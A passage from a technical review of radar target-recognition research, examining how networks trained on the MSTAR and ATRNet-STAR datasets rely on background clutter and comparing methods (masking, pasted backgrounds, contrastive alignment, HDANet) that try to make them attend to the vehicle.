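The pixels may reveal the same information. All of the clutter images come from the Alabama collection, while many of the targets come from Florida, and Wise and colleagues assumed that the difference between collections was insignificant. If every target in mission 2 were a Florida T72, a system that only told Florida ground from Alabama ground would label 108 of the 120 images correctly, missing only the 12 SLICY chips, which also come from Florida. Because AdaptSAPS supplies the right answer after every image, an adaptive system could learn this rule during the mission, and its rising score would look like successful adaptation.

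## Testing on new scenes and new viewing angles

In MSTAR's usual tests, each vehicle sits on the same patch of ground in the training and test images. ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built as a replacement, shows each of its vehicles in several kinds of surroundings and at four widely spaced depression angles, so researchers can train a network in one place and test it in another. Networks that score above 90 percent on the dataset's standard test misidentify most vehicles in unfamiliar places.

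### What ATRNet-STAR contains

The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, which Shaya counts as 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. A drone carried the radar at heights of 120 to 400 metres and flew polygons around each scene to see the vehicles from all sides. The radar's pulses had a bandwidth of 1,200 megahertz, which gives a resolution of about 0.125 metres, more than twice as fine as MSTAR's. The radar worked in X-band, as MSTAR's did, and in Ku-band, which has a shorter wavelength of about 2 centimetres. It recorded four polarisations, one for each combination of horizontal or vertical waves sent and received.

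| Scene | Vehicle types | Step between viewing directions | Bands | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 5° | X | 41,901 |
| Factory | 40 | 30° | X and Ku | 31,843 |
| Sandstone | 40 | 30° | X and Ku | 15,360 |
| Bare soil | 11 | 30° | X and Ku | 4,224 |
| Woodland | 11 | 30° | X and Ku | 4,047 |

These add up to 97,375 chips. Shaya points out that the usual figure of 194,324 includes each image twice, once in ground coordinates and once along the radar's slanted line of sight.

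Even 97,375 overstates the variety. The sandstone scene has 384 chips per vehicle, which is 12 viewing directions times four depression angles, two bands and four polarisations. A network therefore receives images of each vehicle there from only 48 positions, while an MSTAR network receives images of most vehicles from about 300 directions at a single depression angle.

Liu and colleagues made the chips harder than MSTAR's by shifting each vehicle a random distance from the centre of its chip and by placing vehicles near buildings and trees that partly hide them or cast shadows over them. Researchers using MSTAR usually imitate such cover by blacking out part of the chip. However, the annotators couldn't label vehicles that were too hidden, so the dataset lacks the hardest cases.

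### Civilian vehicles as stand-ins

A research group can hire cars and trucks, park them where it likes and publish the images, which it can rarely do with modern tanks. The radar physics is the same for both kinds of vehicle, as is the risk that a network learns the ground instead of the vehicle. Some distinctions between classes are also finer than MSTAR's. Two small cars from different manufacturers count as separate classes, whereas most of MSTAR's classes differ in shape as much as a bulldozer and a tank.

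Failure on this dataset is therefore a warning about military systems, but success would be weaker evidence that they work. Civilian vehicles have no turrets that turn, no gun barrels and no added armour, and nobody tried to hide them. The crews kept the vehicles a set distance apart and mostly flew at night, in light wind and without rain. None of the official tests holds out an individual vehicle, so they can't show whether a network would recognise a second truck of the same model.

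There is some evidence that what networks learn from these vehicles carries over to other targets. Liu and colleagues trained several networks on ATRNet-STAR, then fine-tuned them on other radar datasets with five images per class. The earlier training helped with vehicles and aircraft but made little difference for ships at sea.

One official test, SOC-50, includes military vehicles by adding MSTAR's ten classes to the 40 civilian ones. The counts show that it contains MSTAR's full standard split plus 14,400 civilian chips for training and another 14,400 for testing. The military part is probably easy. MSTAR's chips have coarser resolution and centred vehicles, so a network can identify which dataset a chip comes from and rule out the 40 civilian classes. If ConvNeXt labelled 99 percent of the MSTAR chips correctly, its overall score of 81.6 percent implies about 78 percent accuracy on the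 civilian ones.

### The official tests and their scores

ATRNet-STAR comes with seven fixed tests, so researchers don't have to invent their own splits, as they did with MSTAR. The table shows Liu and colleagues' accuracy for three of the ten networks they tried. HDANet, from Li and colleagues' work on attention modules, learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it.

| Test | Training → test | Training chips | Test chips | ConvNeXt (%) | SARATR-X (%) | HDANet (%) |
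|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | Random 70/30 split | 68,091 | 29,284 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| SOC-50 | Equal random samples of civilian chips, with MSTAR's standard split added | 18,071 | 17,603 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 63.7 |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil → city, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 77,791 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| Depression | 15° → 30°, 45°, 60° | 24,361 | 73,014 | 43.1 | 39.9 | 32.9 |
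| Aspect angle | 0–60° → 60–360° | 18,636 | 78,739 | 21.1 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Band | X → Ku | 27,711 | 27,763 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Polarisation | One → the other three | 24,361 | 73,014 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 63.1 |

The chip counts for the depression test are probably a copying error, since they are identical to those for the polarisation test. Shaya's counts include 22,520 chips at 15 degrees.

Scores stay high when only the band or polarisation changes, because the vehicles, the ground and the viewing directions stay the same. They fall sharply when the scene or the viewing angle changes. HDANet scores highest on new scenes, although it is not the best network on the standard test. Two networks that use the phase of the radar echoes as well as their strength come next, at 29.7 and 26.1 percent. Both do much worse than ConvNeXt when the depression angle changes, which Liu and colleagues attribute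 to phase being more sensitive to changes in angle.

In the aspect-angle test, all ten networks did best on vehicles seen from 300 to 360 degrees, which are roughly mirror images of the training views. ConvNeXt scored 36.6 percent on these views but 26.2 percent on the views from 60 to 120 degrees, which are just as close to the training range. This supports holding out a block of angles together with its mirror image.

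Newer networks have nearly solved SOC-50. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 98.4 percent for SARATR-X-v2, a successor to SARATR-X, and 96.7 percent for its own network.

### The standard test with the vehicle removed

Shaya repeated his background-only and target-only controls on ATRNet-STAR, using the labelled box around each vehicle to place the mask. He used an 80-by-80-pixel square throughout, while the median box is 45 by 45.

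On SOC-40, ConvNeXt-Small scored 90.8 percent with full chips, 87.3 percent with only the square containing the vehicle, and 63.3 percent with only the ground outside the square. Guessing would give 2.5 percent. The full-chip score is lower than Liu and colleagues' 96.0 percent because Shaya limited these runs to 800 chips per class, fewer than half of those available. The same limit applies to all three inputs, so their scores can be compared.

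ATRNet-STAR's five scenes don't prevent a model from using the background to identify the vehicle, because the random split puts each scene in both the training and test sets. If a van stood beside a particular wall in the factory, the wall appears in both its training and test chips. The four polarisations make this worse. If Liu and colleagues drew the chips one at a time, the chance that a test chip's counterparts in the other three polarisations are all in the test set too is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. The other 97 percent of test chips would have at least one counterpart in the training set, showing the same vehicle from the same position in the same band. Bare soil and woodland backgrounds also narrow the choice from 40 vehicle types to 11.

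Because the vehicles are off-centre, the position of the black square might itself help identify the class. For instance, a long truck has less room to move within a chip than a small car. Shaya tested this with a mask-position control, in which the network sees only a map of the blanked-out pixels. It scored 5.2 percent, so position provides a little information about the class, but far too little to explain 63.3 percent.

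Even with this control, parts of the vehicle or its shadow may show outside the square. If a pixel is about as wide as the radar's resolution, the square reaches five or six metres from its centre. At 15 degrees depression, a van two metres high casts a shadow 7.5 metres long, and a long truck might also extend past the square. A larger mask, like the 96-pixel one used on MSTAR, would have been a useful check.

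### New scenes

In the official scene test, models are trained on sandstone and bare soil, which are fairly empty, and tested on the city, factory and woodland. Shaya ran the same controls on this test. The last column gives the accuracy on chips held back from the training scenes.

| What the network sees | All new scenes (%) | Factory (%) | City (%) | Woodland (%) | Training scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
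| Full chip | 22.8 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 96.8 |
| Ground only | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 75.6 |
| Vehicle square only | 30.8 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 | 94.7 |
| Mask position only | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 6.9 |

The network could identify three in four vehicles from the ground alone in the training scenes, but the ground is almost no help in new scenes. The ground-only score there is 6.9 percent, less than two points above what the network gets from the position of the mask. This makes it less likely that shadows and protruding parts explain much of the 63.3 percent on SOC-40, since they would still give some help in a new scene.

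The surroundings also lowered accuracy. When Shaya removed them, accuracy rose by eight points, with gains in all three scenes. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixels of a van add 3 to the network's score for the correct class and 2 to its score for a similar van. On the training scenes, familiar ground adds another 2 to the correct class. In the city, a wall resembles the ground that the similar van stood on, so it adds 2 to the wrong class, which then wins by 4 to 3. If the wall is blacked out, the correct class wins by 3 to 2.

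Liu and colleagues had suspected that background interference caused the low scores, and the eight-point gain supports this. But removing the background could also help a network that had never linked vehicles to ground, for example if bright walls interfered with its predictions. Shaya's rescaling of brightness may also contribute to the gain. On a full chip, a wall covering a few hundred pixels can set the top of the scale and make the vehicle look darker, whereas the scale for a vehicle-only chip leaves out most of the wall.

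Most of the loss remains when everything outside the square around the vehicle is hidden, and accuracy still drops from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. About two-thirds of a typical square is ground and shadow, so some misleading background is left. The vehicle also looks different in a city, where trees and buildings cover parts of it and echoes bounce between it and nearby walls.

The training views are sparse as well. City images are five degrees apart and training images 30 degrees apart, so at least five-sixths of the city's viewing directions have no exact match in training. This may not matter much, since the network did about as well in the city as in the factory, where the views are also 30 degrees apart. However, Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles and imaged the factory several times, so its directions may not match the training ones either. The 96.8 percent on the training scenes may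 also be inflated, because Shaya measured it on a tenth of the official training set. If the images left for training included some that differed from those chips only in band or polarisation, the chips were easy to recognise.

His vehicle-only network scored 30.8 percent with no change to the network's design, close to HDANet's 33.6 percent, the best official score, though neither would be much use in practice. Programs that find vehicles as well as name them also do much worse on new scenes. In Liu and colleagues' detection tests, the best detector on new scenes reached 37.2 percent in mean average precision, which rewards both correct boxes and correct names, compared with 90.9 percent on the standard test.

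### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs. A network pretrained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle, and SARATR-X is a good candidate for testing this. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 unlabeled radar images by hiding patches of each image and having the network predict the missing content. Shaya fine-tuned the public version on the same chips as ConvNeXt-Small and repeated the controls.

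| Test | Input | SARATR-X (%) | ConvNeXt-Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR standard | Full chip | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MSTAR standard | Ground only | 79.2 | 73.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR SOC-40 | Full chip | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| ATRNet-STAR SOC-40 | Ground only | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| New scenes | Full chip | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| New scenes | Vehicle square only | 26.1 | 30.8 |
| New scenes | Ground only | 6.0 | 6.9 |

When given only the ground, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt on both datasets and in every run, while their full-chip scores were almost the same. Shaya concludes that pretraining on radar images strengthens the background shortcut. The experiment shows that SARATR-X is better at identifying a vehicle from its surroundings alone, but not how much it uses them when the vehicle is visible. The scene test hints that it uses them more than ConvNeXt does, since removing the surroundings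 raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, but the difference is small.

Shaya suggests a possible reason, which he hasn't tested. Most of a radar image is ground, so a network that learns by filling in hidden patches gets a lot of practice at modelling terrain texture. Within one collection, that helps it tell the classes apart.

The ranking of the two networks on new scenes is much less certain. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order from Shaya, with SARATR-X at 19.5 percent and ConvNeXt at 16.5. The training methods differed. Liu and colleagues froze some of the early layers of SARATR-X and the other transformer networks because updating every weight tended to cause overfitting, whereas Shaya updated the whole network. He also enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels to suit SARATR-X, used one training recipe for each network and didn't search for better settings.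 In woodland, ConvNeXt scored 4.2 and 20.0 percent in the two studies, so the recipe can matter more than the choice between these networks. In both studies, SARATR-X got at least four out of five vehicles wrong in new scenes.

Larger pretraining sets can also include images of the test scenes. Wu and colleagues pretrained their network on 367,285 radar images, including all 68,091 training chips of SOC-40. They report excluding test images, but this can't be true for the scene test they also use. SOC-40 and the scene test divide the same 97,375 chips differently, and the scene test uses 77,791 of them as test chips. At least 48,507 of those, or 62 percent, must therefore have been in the pretraining set. Pretraining didn't use their labels, but it exposed the network to the streets, factory yards and trees that are supposed to be new in the test. A clean scene test would exclude all images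 of the test scenes from pretraining.

### Gaps in depression angle

MSTAR's usual depression-angle test has three classes, and most methods stay above 95 percent accuracy when the angle rises from 17 to 30 degrees. Accuracy drops much more in Liu and colleagues' 40-class test, where ConvNeXt trained at 15 degrees scored 63.2 percent at 30 degrees, 45.1 percent at 45 and 21.3 percent at 60.

Those results leave open whether a network needs more images or images from more angles. Shaya separated the two by training every network on 230 chips per class, divided equally among its training angles. He tested each network at each angle left out of its training, and ran all 14 combinations of one, two or three training angles three times each. The table shows the networks trained at a single angle.

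| Trained at | Tested at 15° (%) | Tested at 30° (%) | Tested at 45° (%) | Tested at 60° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

Average accuracy over all the combinations was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. The single-angle networks scored 83 to 89 percent at their training angles.

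Training on more angles didn't help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. Adding a distant angle could hurt because it left fewer chips from the useful one. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, while one trained at both 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9 percent. Extra angles might help if there were more chips at every angle, but Shaya did not test that. At large gaps, though, more data from the wrong angle seems to do little. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt was trained on more than twice as many chips at 15 degrees as Shaya's and did no better at 60 degrees, although the two training recipes differed.

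Shaya concludes that accuracy depends largely on the gap to the nearest training angle. The averages support this, but the size of the gap doesn't fully explain the results. At a gap of 15 degrees, individual results ranged from 36.7 to 72.5 percent, a wider spread than the difference between the averages at 15 and 45 degrees. Moving between 30 and 45 degrees lowers accuracy far less than moving between 45 and 60.

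One reason is geometric. The 2025 survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* notes that even small changes in depression angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. The table shows two larger effects, calculated for a van two metres high: how much the shadow's length changes between neighbouring angles, and how far the roof's apparent position moves towards the radar.

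| Pair of angles | Change in shadow length (m) | Shift of the roof (m) | Accuracy in each direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° and 30° | 4.0 | 0.6 | 54.6 and 58.5 |
| 30° and 45° | 1.5 | 0.8 | 71.0 and 71.9 |
| 45° and 60° | 0.8 | 1.5 | 41.6 and 49.8 |

Shaya suggests that shadows, roof positions and bright points all change fastest at steep angles. Roof positions do, but shadows change fastest at shallow angles. Networks transfer best between 30 and 45 degrees, where neither change is at its largest, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

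The angle experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the ground. The networks saw whole chips, and the vehicles stood in the same places in training and testing, so some of the 57 percent may come from surroundings that look familiar from 15 degrees away. Running the background-only control at each gap would show how much. Because the dataset's angles are 15 degrees apart, it can't be used to measure how accuracy falls over smaller gaps, which matters to anyone deciding how many angles to collect.

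### Simulated training images

The SAMPLE dataset pairs measured chips of ten military vehicle types with simulated chips of the same vehicles at the same angles, made by tracing radar rays around 3D computer models. In the usual test, a network trains on 806 simulated chips at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees, then labels 539 measured chips at 17 degrees.

Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones removes the background shortcut almost completely. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulated ground is the same kind of uniform random rough surface in every chip, so a network can't learn which vehicle stood on which patch of real grass. A high score is therefore much better evidence of vehicle recognition than a high score on MSTAR. A low score is harder to interpret because the measured ground differs from the simulated ground in brightness and speckle,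 so a network may fail because the vehicle models are inaccurate or because real grass is unfamiliar.

The test is also easier than it would be with simulations of an enemy vehicle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* and *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) both object that SAMPLE's creators used detailed records of the actual vehicles to make the simulations match the measurements. An analyst who has only photographs of a foreign tank couldn't do this. The images also all come from a 70-degree range of directions, so a network never has to recognise a vehicle from behind.

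Results on SAMPLE suggest that pixel preparation matters a great deal. *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* compared more than thirty network designs, most of them developed for photographs, with six ways of preparing the chips. Each combination was trained 100 times because results varied from run to run. The method that generally worked best kept only the 400 brightest pixels of each chip and rounded them to six levels. Kreucher attributes its success to the huge range of brightness in radar images, where a few very bright pixels can otherwise dominate the training. But 400 pixels are only 2.4 percent of a chip, and the brightest ones mostly belong to the vehicle, so the method also removes nearly all of the ground. That would help a network that has never seen real grass. Comparing the method with a version that rounds the brightness but keeps every pixel would show which effect matters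 more.

Three other collections would test recognition of military vehicles on varied ground more directly, but Liu and colleagues' catalogue marks none of them as openly available. One is a set of scale models with different laboratory backgrounds in the training and test images, but only two vehicle types. The QinetiQ dataset that Schumacher and Rosenbach compared with MSTAR has nine vehicle types, off-centre vehicles and stronger clutter. NUAAminiSAR, from 2022, shows eight military vehicles and an aircraft in a Chinese defence park at several depression angles.

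## Removing or changing the background during training

Training on ordinary MSTAR chips doesn't favour the vehicle over the grass, since a network can lower its loss by using either. Researchers have tried to change this by cutting the vehicle out of its chip, pasting it onto other ground, and penalising features that change when the ground does. Nearly all of these methods depend on identifying which pixels belong to the vehicle, and many of their weaknesses come from how they do this.

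### Cutting the vehicle out

The simplest method keeps a square at the centre of the chip and blanks the rest. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on central squares of 40, 64 and 88 pixels and on the whole 128-pixel chip. Accuracy fell steadily as the square grew, and they concluded that the background interferes with learning about the vehicle.

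Shaya's ConvNeXt-Small, by contrast, did slightly better on whole chips than on the central 64 pixels, and so did his small network, at 80.6 against 78.5 percent. Dong and colleagues trained these two networks without data augmentation, whereas Shaya flipped and shifted his images, which may explain the disagreement. The standard test can't show the main benefit of cropping, because its test chips have the same ground as its training chips.

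Cropping also requires knowing the vehicle's size and position in advance. A 40-pixel square is 8 metres wide, and the body of a T72 fills about two-fifths of it, so most of the square is still ground and shadow. The longest vehicles in MSTAR measure 9.5 metres and can extend past the square's edges. Li and colleagues, who developed HDANet, found that clutter still interfered after they cropped chips to a quarter of their original size, because the clutter closest to the vehicle remained.

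Thresholding finds the vehicle by its brightness. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector compares each pixel with the ground around it and keeps the pixel if

x > μ + kσ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the nearby clutter, and k sets how many ground pixels pass by accident. Li and colleagues used such a detector to remove the clutter and shadow from MSTAR chips, then trained two networks on the result: A-ConvNet, and ECCNet, which has an attention module. The table compares them with the same networks trained on whole chips.

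| Test | A-ConvNet, whole chip (%) | A-ConvNet, cut out (%) | ECCNet, whole chip (%) | ECCNet, cut out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten classes | 98.1 | 94.9 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| Depression angle, 17° to 30° | 89.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| T72s with other equipment | 96.7 | 91.4 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Other fields of grass | 69.1 | 85.3 | 76.9 | 83.4 |

The last row uses the BRDM2, ZSU23/4 and T72 chips from MSTAR's other scenes. The networks trained on 1,772 chips from one field, at 30 and 45 degrees depression, and labelled 743 chips from two others. Removing the background around the vehicle lowered accuracy by two or three points on the training field and raised it by 16 and 6 points on the other two. Some of the remaining errors may come from vehicle parts that the crews moved between scenes.

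Cutting lowered accuracy on the T72 variants by more than five points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the gun barrel, which is visible in the shadow.

A threshold also lets the ground influence the result indirectly. Bright grass can hide the weaker parts of a vehicle, and an isolated bright patch can be mistaken for part of it. Peng and colleagues measured the effect with ResNet18 trained only on cut-out vehicles. With outlines estimated from each image, the network scored 95.2 percent on the standard test but lost 40.9 percentage points when they replaced the clutter in the test chips with clutter from elsewhere. Although the network never received the clutter itself, the new clutter changed the outlines.

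With SARbake masks, the same experiment gave 97.3 percent, close to the 97.2 percent Heiligers and Huizing reported for the vehicle alone, and showed no loss under new clutter. SARbake's masks come from 3D models of the vehicles, so choosing the right mask requires knowing which vehicle is in the chip. Peng and colleagues point out that a user is unlikely to have such a mask before identifying the target. These scores therefore don't show that a working system could reach 97 percent this way.

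HDANet avoids this problem by learning its own mask. Part of the network produces a grid of weights that multiply the network's internal features, so features from grass should end up near zero. Many attention modules calculate such weights with a sigmoid function, which turns an input of 0 into 0.5, so features from a patch of ground with no response are only halved. HDANet uses a truncated tanh function, which turns 0 into 0.

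Two additional terms in the loss shape HDANet's mask. One rewards agreement with a rough outline of the vehicle, which Li and colleagues made by averaging several heat maps from a pretrained VGG16 to remove isolated bright points in the clutter. The other penalises large masks, since a vehicle covers little of the chip. At test time the network needs only the image, but if the heat maps used in training include some ground, HDANet will learn to keep it.

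### What cutting leaves in and takes out

A mask made from a 3D model of a T72 has the tank's full outline, but much of that outline is invisible in the radar image because the sides facing away from the radar return little energy. Blackening everything outside the mask therefore adds a silhouette that the radar did not record. Li and colleagues cite Heiligers and Huizing's finding that a network given hard-edged masks may respond to the edges instead of the vehicle's echoes. Training a network only on the masks, filled with white, would show how much of the 97 percent could come from the silhouettes.

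Cutting also removes any multipath echoes that land outside the vehicle's outline, but losing the shadow matters more. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* gives the network the shadow's outline together with the image of the vehicle. Shadow pixels are close to zero, so they carry little information besides that outline. The shadow's outline changes with the depression angle, however, so a network that relies on it may do worse at a new angle.

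Cutting out the vehicle doesn't always remove the effect of the ground's brightness. Suppose the conversion software scales each chip to an average brightness of 20, and a vehicle with a brightness of 200 fills 5 percent of the chip. If the grass has a brightness of 10, the chip averages 19.5 before scaling, and the vehicle comes out at 205. If the grass has a brightness of 20, the chip averages 29, and the same vehicle comes out at 138. Cutting out the vehicle after scaling leaves this difference in place, so the cut has to come before the scaling.

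In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 on the JPEG versions of MSTAR chips, in which the ground around the BRDM2 at 30 degrees was much brighter than the ground around the 2S1. The network scored 97.2 percent, but it fell to 65.3 percent on new test images made from the raw data with balanced contrast. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the new images. A network both trained and tested on balanced images, which avoids this problem, averaged 88.5 percent, so at least some of the original score probably came from brightness differences that the conversion to JPEG had created or enlarged.

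### Pasting vehicles onto other ground

Pasting in a new background keeps a full scene around the vehicle but breaks the link between the vehicle and its ground. The MSTAR release includes radar images of terrain without any target vehicles, and Geng and colleagues cut these into 1,159 clutter chips showing grass, trees, streams, roads, parking lots and small buildings. They chose 175 representative chips and divided them into a training pool and a test pool. They used the SARbake masks to separate the vehicle, shadow and clutter, then replaced the clutter pixels in MSTAR images of five vehicle types with a random chip from the relevant pool.

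| Network | Original clutter throughout (%) | New clutter in test only (%) | New clutter in both (%) | Two new backgrounds per training chip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL (small network) | 98.1 | 38.6 | 91.5 | 96.0 |
| A-ConvNet | 99.0 | 54.2 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Heiligers and Huizing's network | 98.4 | 54.7 | 87.1 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 99.8 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 |

Geng and colleagues report that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent, the figure Shaya repeats, but one of their four networks did much worse. Always naming the most common class would score just under 25 percent, so the networks still recognised some vehicles against new backgrounds. Training on pasted backgrounds recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the test backgrounds came from a separate pool.

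The high scores in the last two columns need some caution because the same masks produced the training and test chips. Each pasted vehicle has a visible seam along the outline of its 3D model. A network could learn to recognise this seam, which would help it just as much in the test. The two pools may also be more alike than their separation suggests, since chips cut from neighbouring parts of one terrain image can look similar.

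The seam may also account for part of the drop in the second column. Pasting each vehicle onto a different chip of its own usual ground would create a similar seam but keep the familiar grass. Subtracting the drop this causes from the total drop would give a better estimate of the effect of new ground.

Peng and colleagues left each vehicle on its original ground and made only the clutter darker or brighter by 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4. Six ordinary networks lost 24 to 63 points when the clutter was darker and 35 to 73 when it was brighter. The texture of the grass stayed the same and the seam between vehicle and clutter was faint, so these losses are strong evidence that the networks depended on the brightness of the clutter relative to the vehicle.

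Their results also help explain the earlier experiments with blackened chips. The six networks lost 8 to 19 more points when the clutter was replaced with black than when it was replaced with real clutter from elsewhere. This supports the suspicion that black regions exaggerate how much a network depends on the ground.

Some methods change the contrast of the whole image instead of swapping the ground. Geng and colleagues did this for SAMPLE, where the simulated ground is much fainter than the measured ground. They made three versions of each simulated training chip with different contrast, which raised ResNet18's average accuracy on measured chips from 91.9 to 94.5 percent. The other three networks gained three to five points. Geng and colleagues interpret this as teaching the network that the background is irrelevant, though the change also alters the vehicle's pixels. They expect no benefit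 when all the training images are measured.

### Rewarding the same features on any ground

A network trained on pasted chips may learn a separate rule for each kind of ground. Peng and colleagues designed contrastive feature alignment to make the network compute nearly the same features for a vehicle on any ground.

They start with a network that already does well on MSTAR. For every training chip x, they make a second version x̃ that keeps the vehicle and shadow but replaces the clutter. The replacement is random noise with a probability of 80 percent and black otherwise. Both versions go through the network, and training minimises

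L = ½ · [ CE(x, y) + CE(x̃, y) ] + λ · A

Here y is the correct class, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. Both versions must therefore lead to the right answer. The alignment term A compares their features at the last convolutional layer:

A = (1 / (b·c·h·w)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) · D(i, j)

For a layer with c channels (feature maps), D(i, j) is the squared difference between channel j's maps for the two versions of chip i, which differ in clutter, summed over all cells. The weight w(i, j) is c · D(i, j) / Σⱼ D(i, j), so the weights for each chip average 1, and channels that change more when the clutter changes get more weight. If a layer has two channels with differences of 1 and 9, their weights are 0.2 and 1.8. Their weighted sum is 16.4 instead of 10, and 16.2 of it comes from the second channel.

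A network could make A zero by producing the same features for every chip, but then it couldn't tell the vehicles apart, and the cross-entropy terms would be high. Peng and colleagues set λ, which controls the balance, to 1.

They tested the trained networks on chips with real clutter, taken at random from MSTAR's terrain images. This clutter was new to the networks because training had used only noise and black as replacements. The table gives accuracy on all ten classes, calculated by subtracting the published losses from the published scores.

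| Network | Ordinary training, original chips (%) | Ordinary training, new clutter (%) | Alignment, original chips (%) | Alignment, new clutter (%) | Alignment, clutter 3 dB brighter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9 | 50.3 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 93.2 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7 | 48.8 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0 | 27.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| ResNet18 | 98.4 | 41.7 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
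| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1 | 23.4 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 75.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0 | 33.2 | 97.8 | 94.1 | 76.3 |

The method lowered accuracy on the original chips by at most 1.3 points and removed nearly all of the drop caused by new clutter. Brighter clutter still lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points for the three networks designed for photographs, and by less than five points for the other three, which were designed for radar images.

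The alignment term seems to account for only a small part of ResNet18's 54-point gain on new clutter. When Peng and colleagues set λ to zero, which leaves ordinary training on both versions of each chip, ResNet18 scored a little over four points lower. Most of the gain probably came from training on the altered chips. The channel weights added only 0.26 points over a plain squared difference.

Peng and colleagues used the SARbake masks to make both the altered training chips and the test chips with new clutter, so their experiment is open to the same doubt as Geng and colleagues'. However, half of their training inputs were untouched chips, and the networks still labelled untouched test chips almost as well as before. Peng and colleagues also caution that a network focused on the vehicle may be easier to fool by tampering with the vehicle's own pixels.

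HDANet uses alignment for a different purpose. Li and colleagues make two altered versions of each chip by rotating it up to five degrees, adding noise or replacing up to 5 percent of its pixels with random values. These changes imitate small differences in how a vehicle reflects the radar. The mask is supposed to deal with the ground, so the network aligns only the features that pass through it. The loss is

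L = L_class + L_align + 0.1 · L_outline + 0.01 · L_size

where L_align falls as the angle between the two versions' feature vectors shrinks, and the last two terms shape the mask.

HDANet scored 94.8 percent on MSTAR chips from other grass fields, against 76.9 percent for ECCNet, the best of the five existing networks trained on whole chips. Li and colleagues then added HDANet's components one at a time to a network similar to ECCNet but without its attention module or image-reconstruction task. That network scored 86.6 percent on its own, 87.1 percent with the altered chips, 92.3 percent with the mask also added, and 94.8 percent with the alignment as well.

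More than half of HDANet's advantage over ECCNet therefore existed before any of these additions. Li and colleagues argue that the two missing parts encourage a network to use clutter, since it must represent the ground to reconstruct it. Other differences in design may also have helped, and the starting network's scores varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 7.3 points). Li and colleagues also studied the method's settings on this same scene test, so the 94.8 percent result may be slightly too high.

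### Using the ground as a decoy

Contrastive learning usually trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to copies of different images. On MSTAR this can train the network to use the grass, because two copies of a T72 chip show the same field, while a truck chip usually shows another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, reversed this arrangement. They use a CFAR detector to separate each vehicle from its ground, then paste the vehicle onto the ground of another class. The network has to give the original and the pasted version similar features. It also has to give the original different features from those of other vehicles pasted onto the original's ground. The loss for each comparison is

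L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two versions of the same vehicle, sₖ is the similarity to the k-th other vehicle, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose there is one other vehicle and τ is 0.5. A network that looks at the ground might give s⁺ = 0.1 and sₖ = 0.9, for a loss of 1.78. A network that looks at the vehicle might give the opposite values, for a loss of 0.18. The full method averages two comparisons of this kind with the usual contrastive loss.

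Zhang and colleagues' method scored 96.2 percent on the standard test, the same as SimCLR, the contrastive method it builds on. When they pasted the test vehicles onto backgrounds from random other classes, SimCLR fell to 54.4 percent, while their method scored 94.4. Its weakest class was the BRDM2, at 83 percent, with 24 of 274 chips misclassified as 2S1.

This test is demanding because the background suggests the wrong class, but it uses only background patches from training, which the network had already learned to disregard. The method also needs the class label of the image each background came from, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as self-supervised, meaning that it learns without labels. If their detector keeps only a vehicle's bright pixels, the shadow stays with the background. A T72 pasted onto a truck's background would then appear with the truck's shadow, which would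 teach the network to disregard shadows as well.

### A causal correction without a mask

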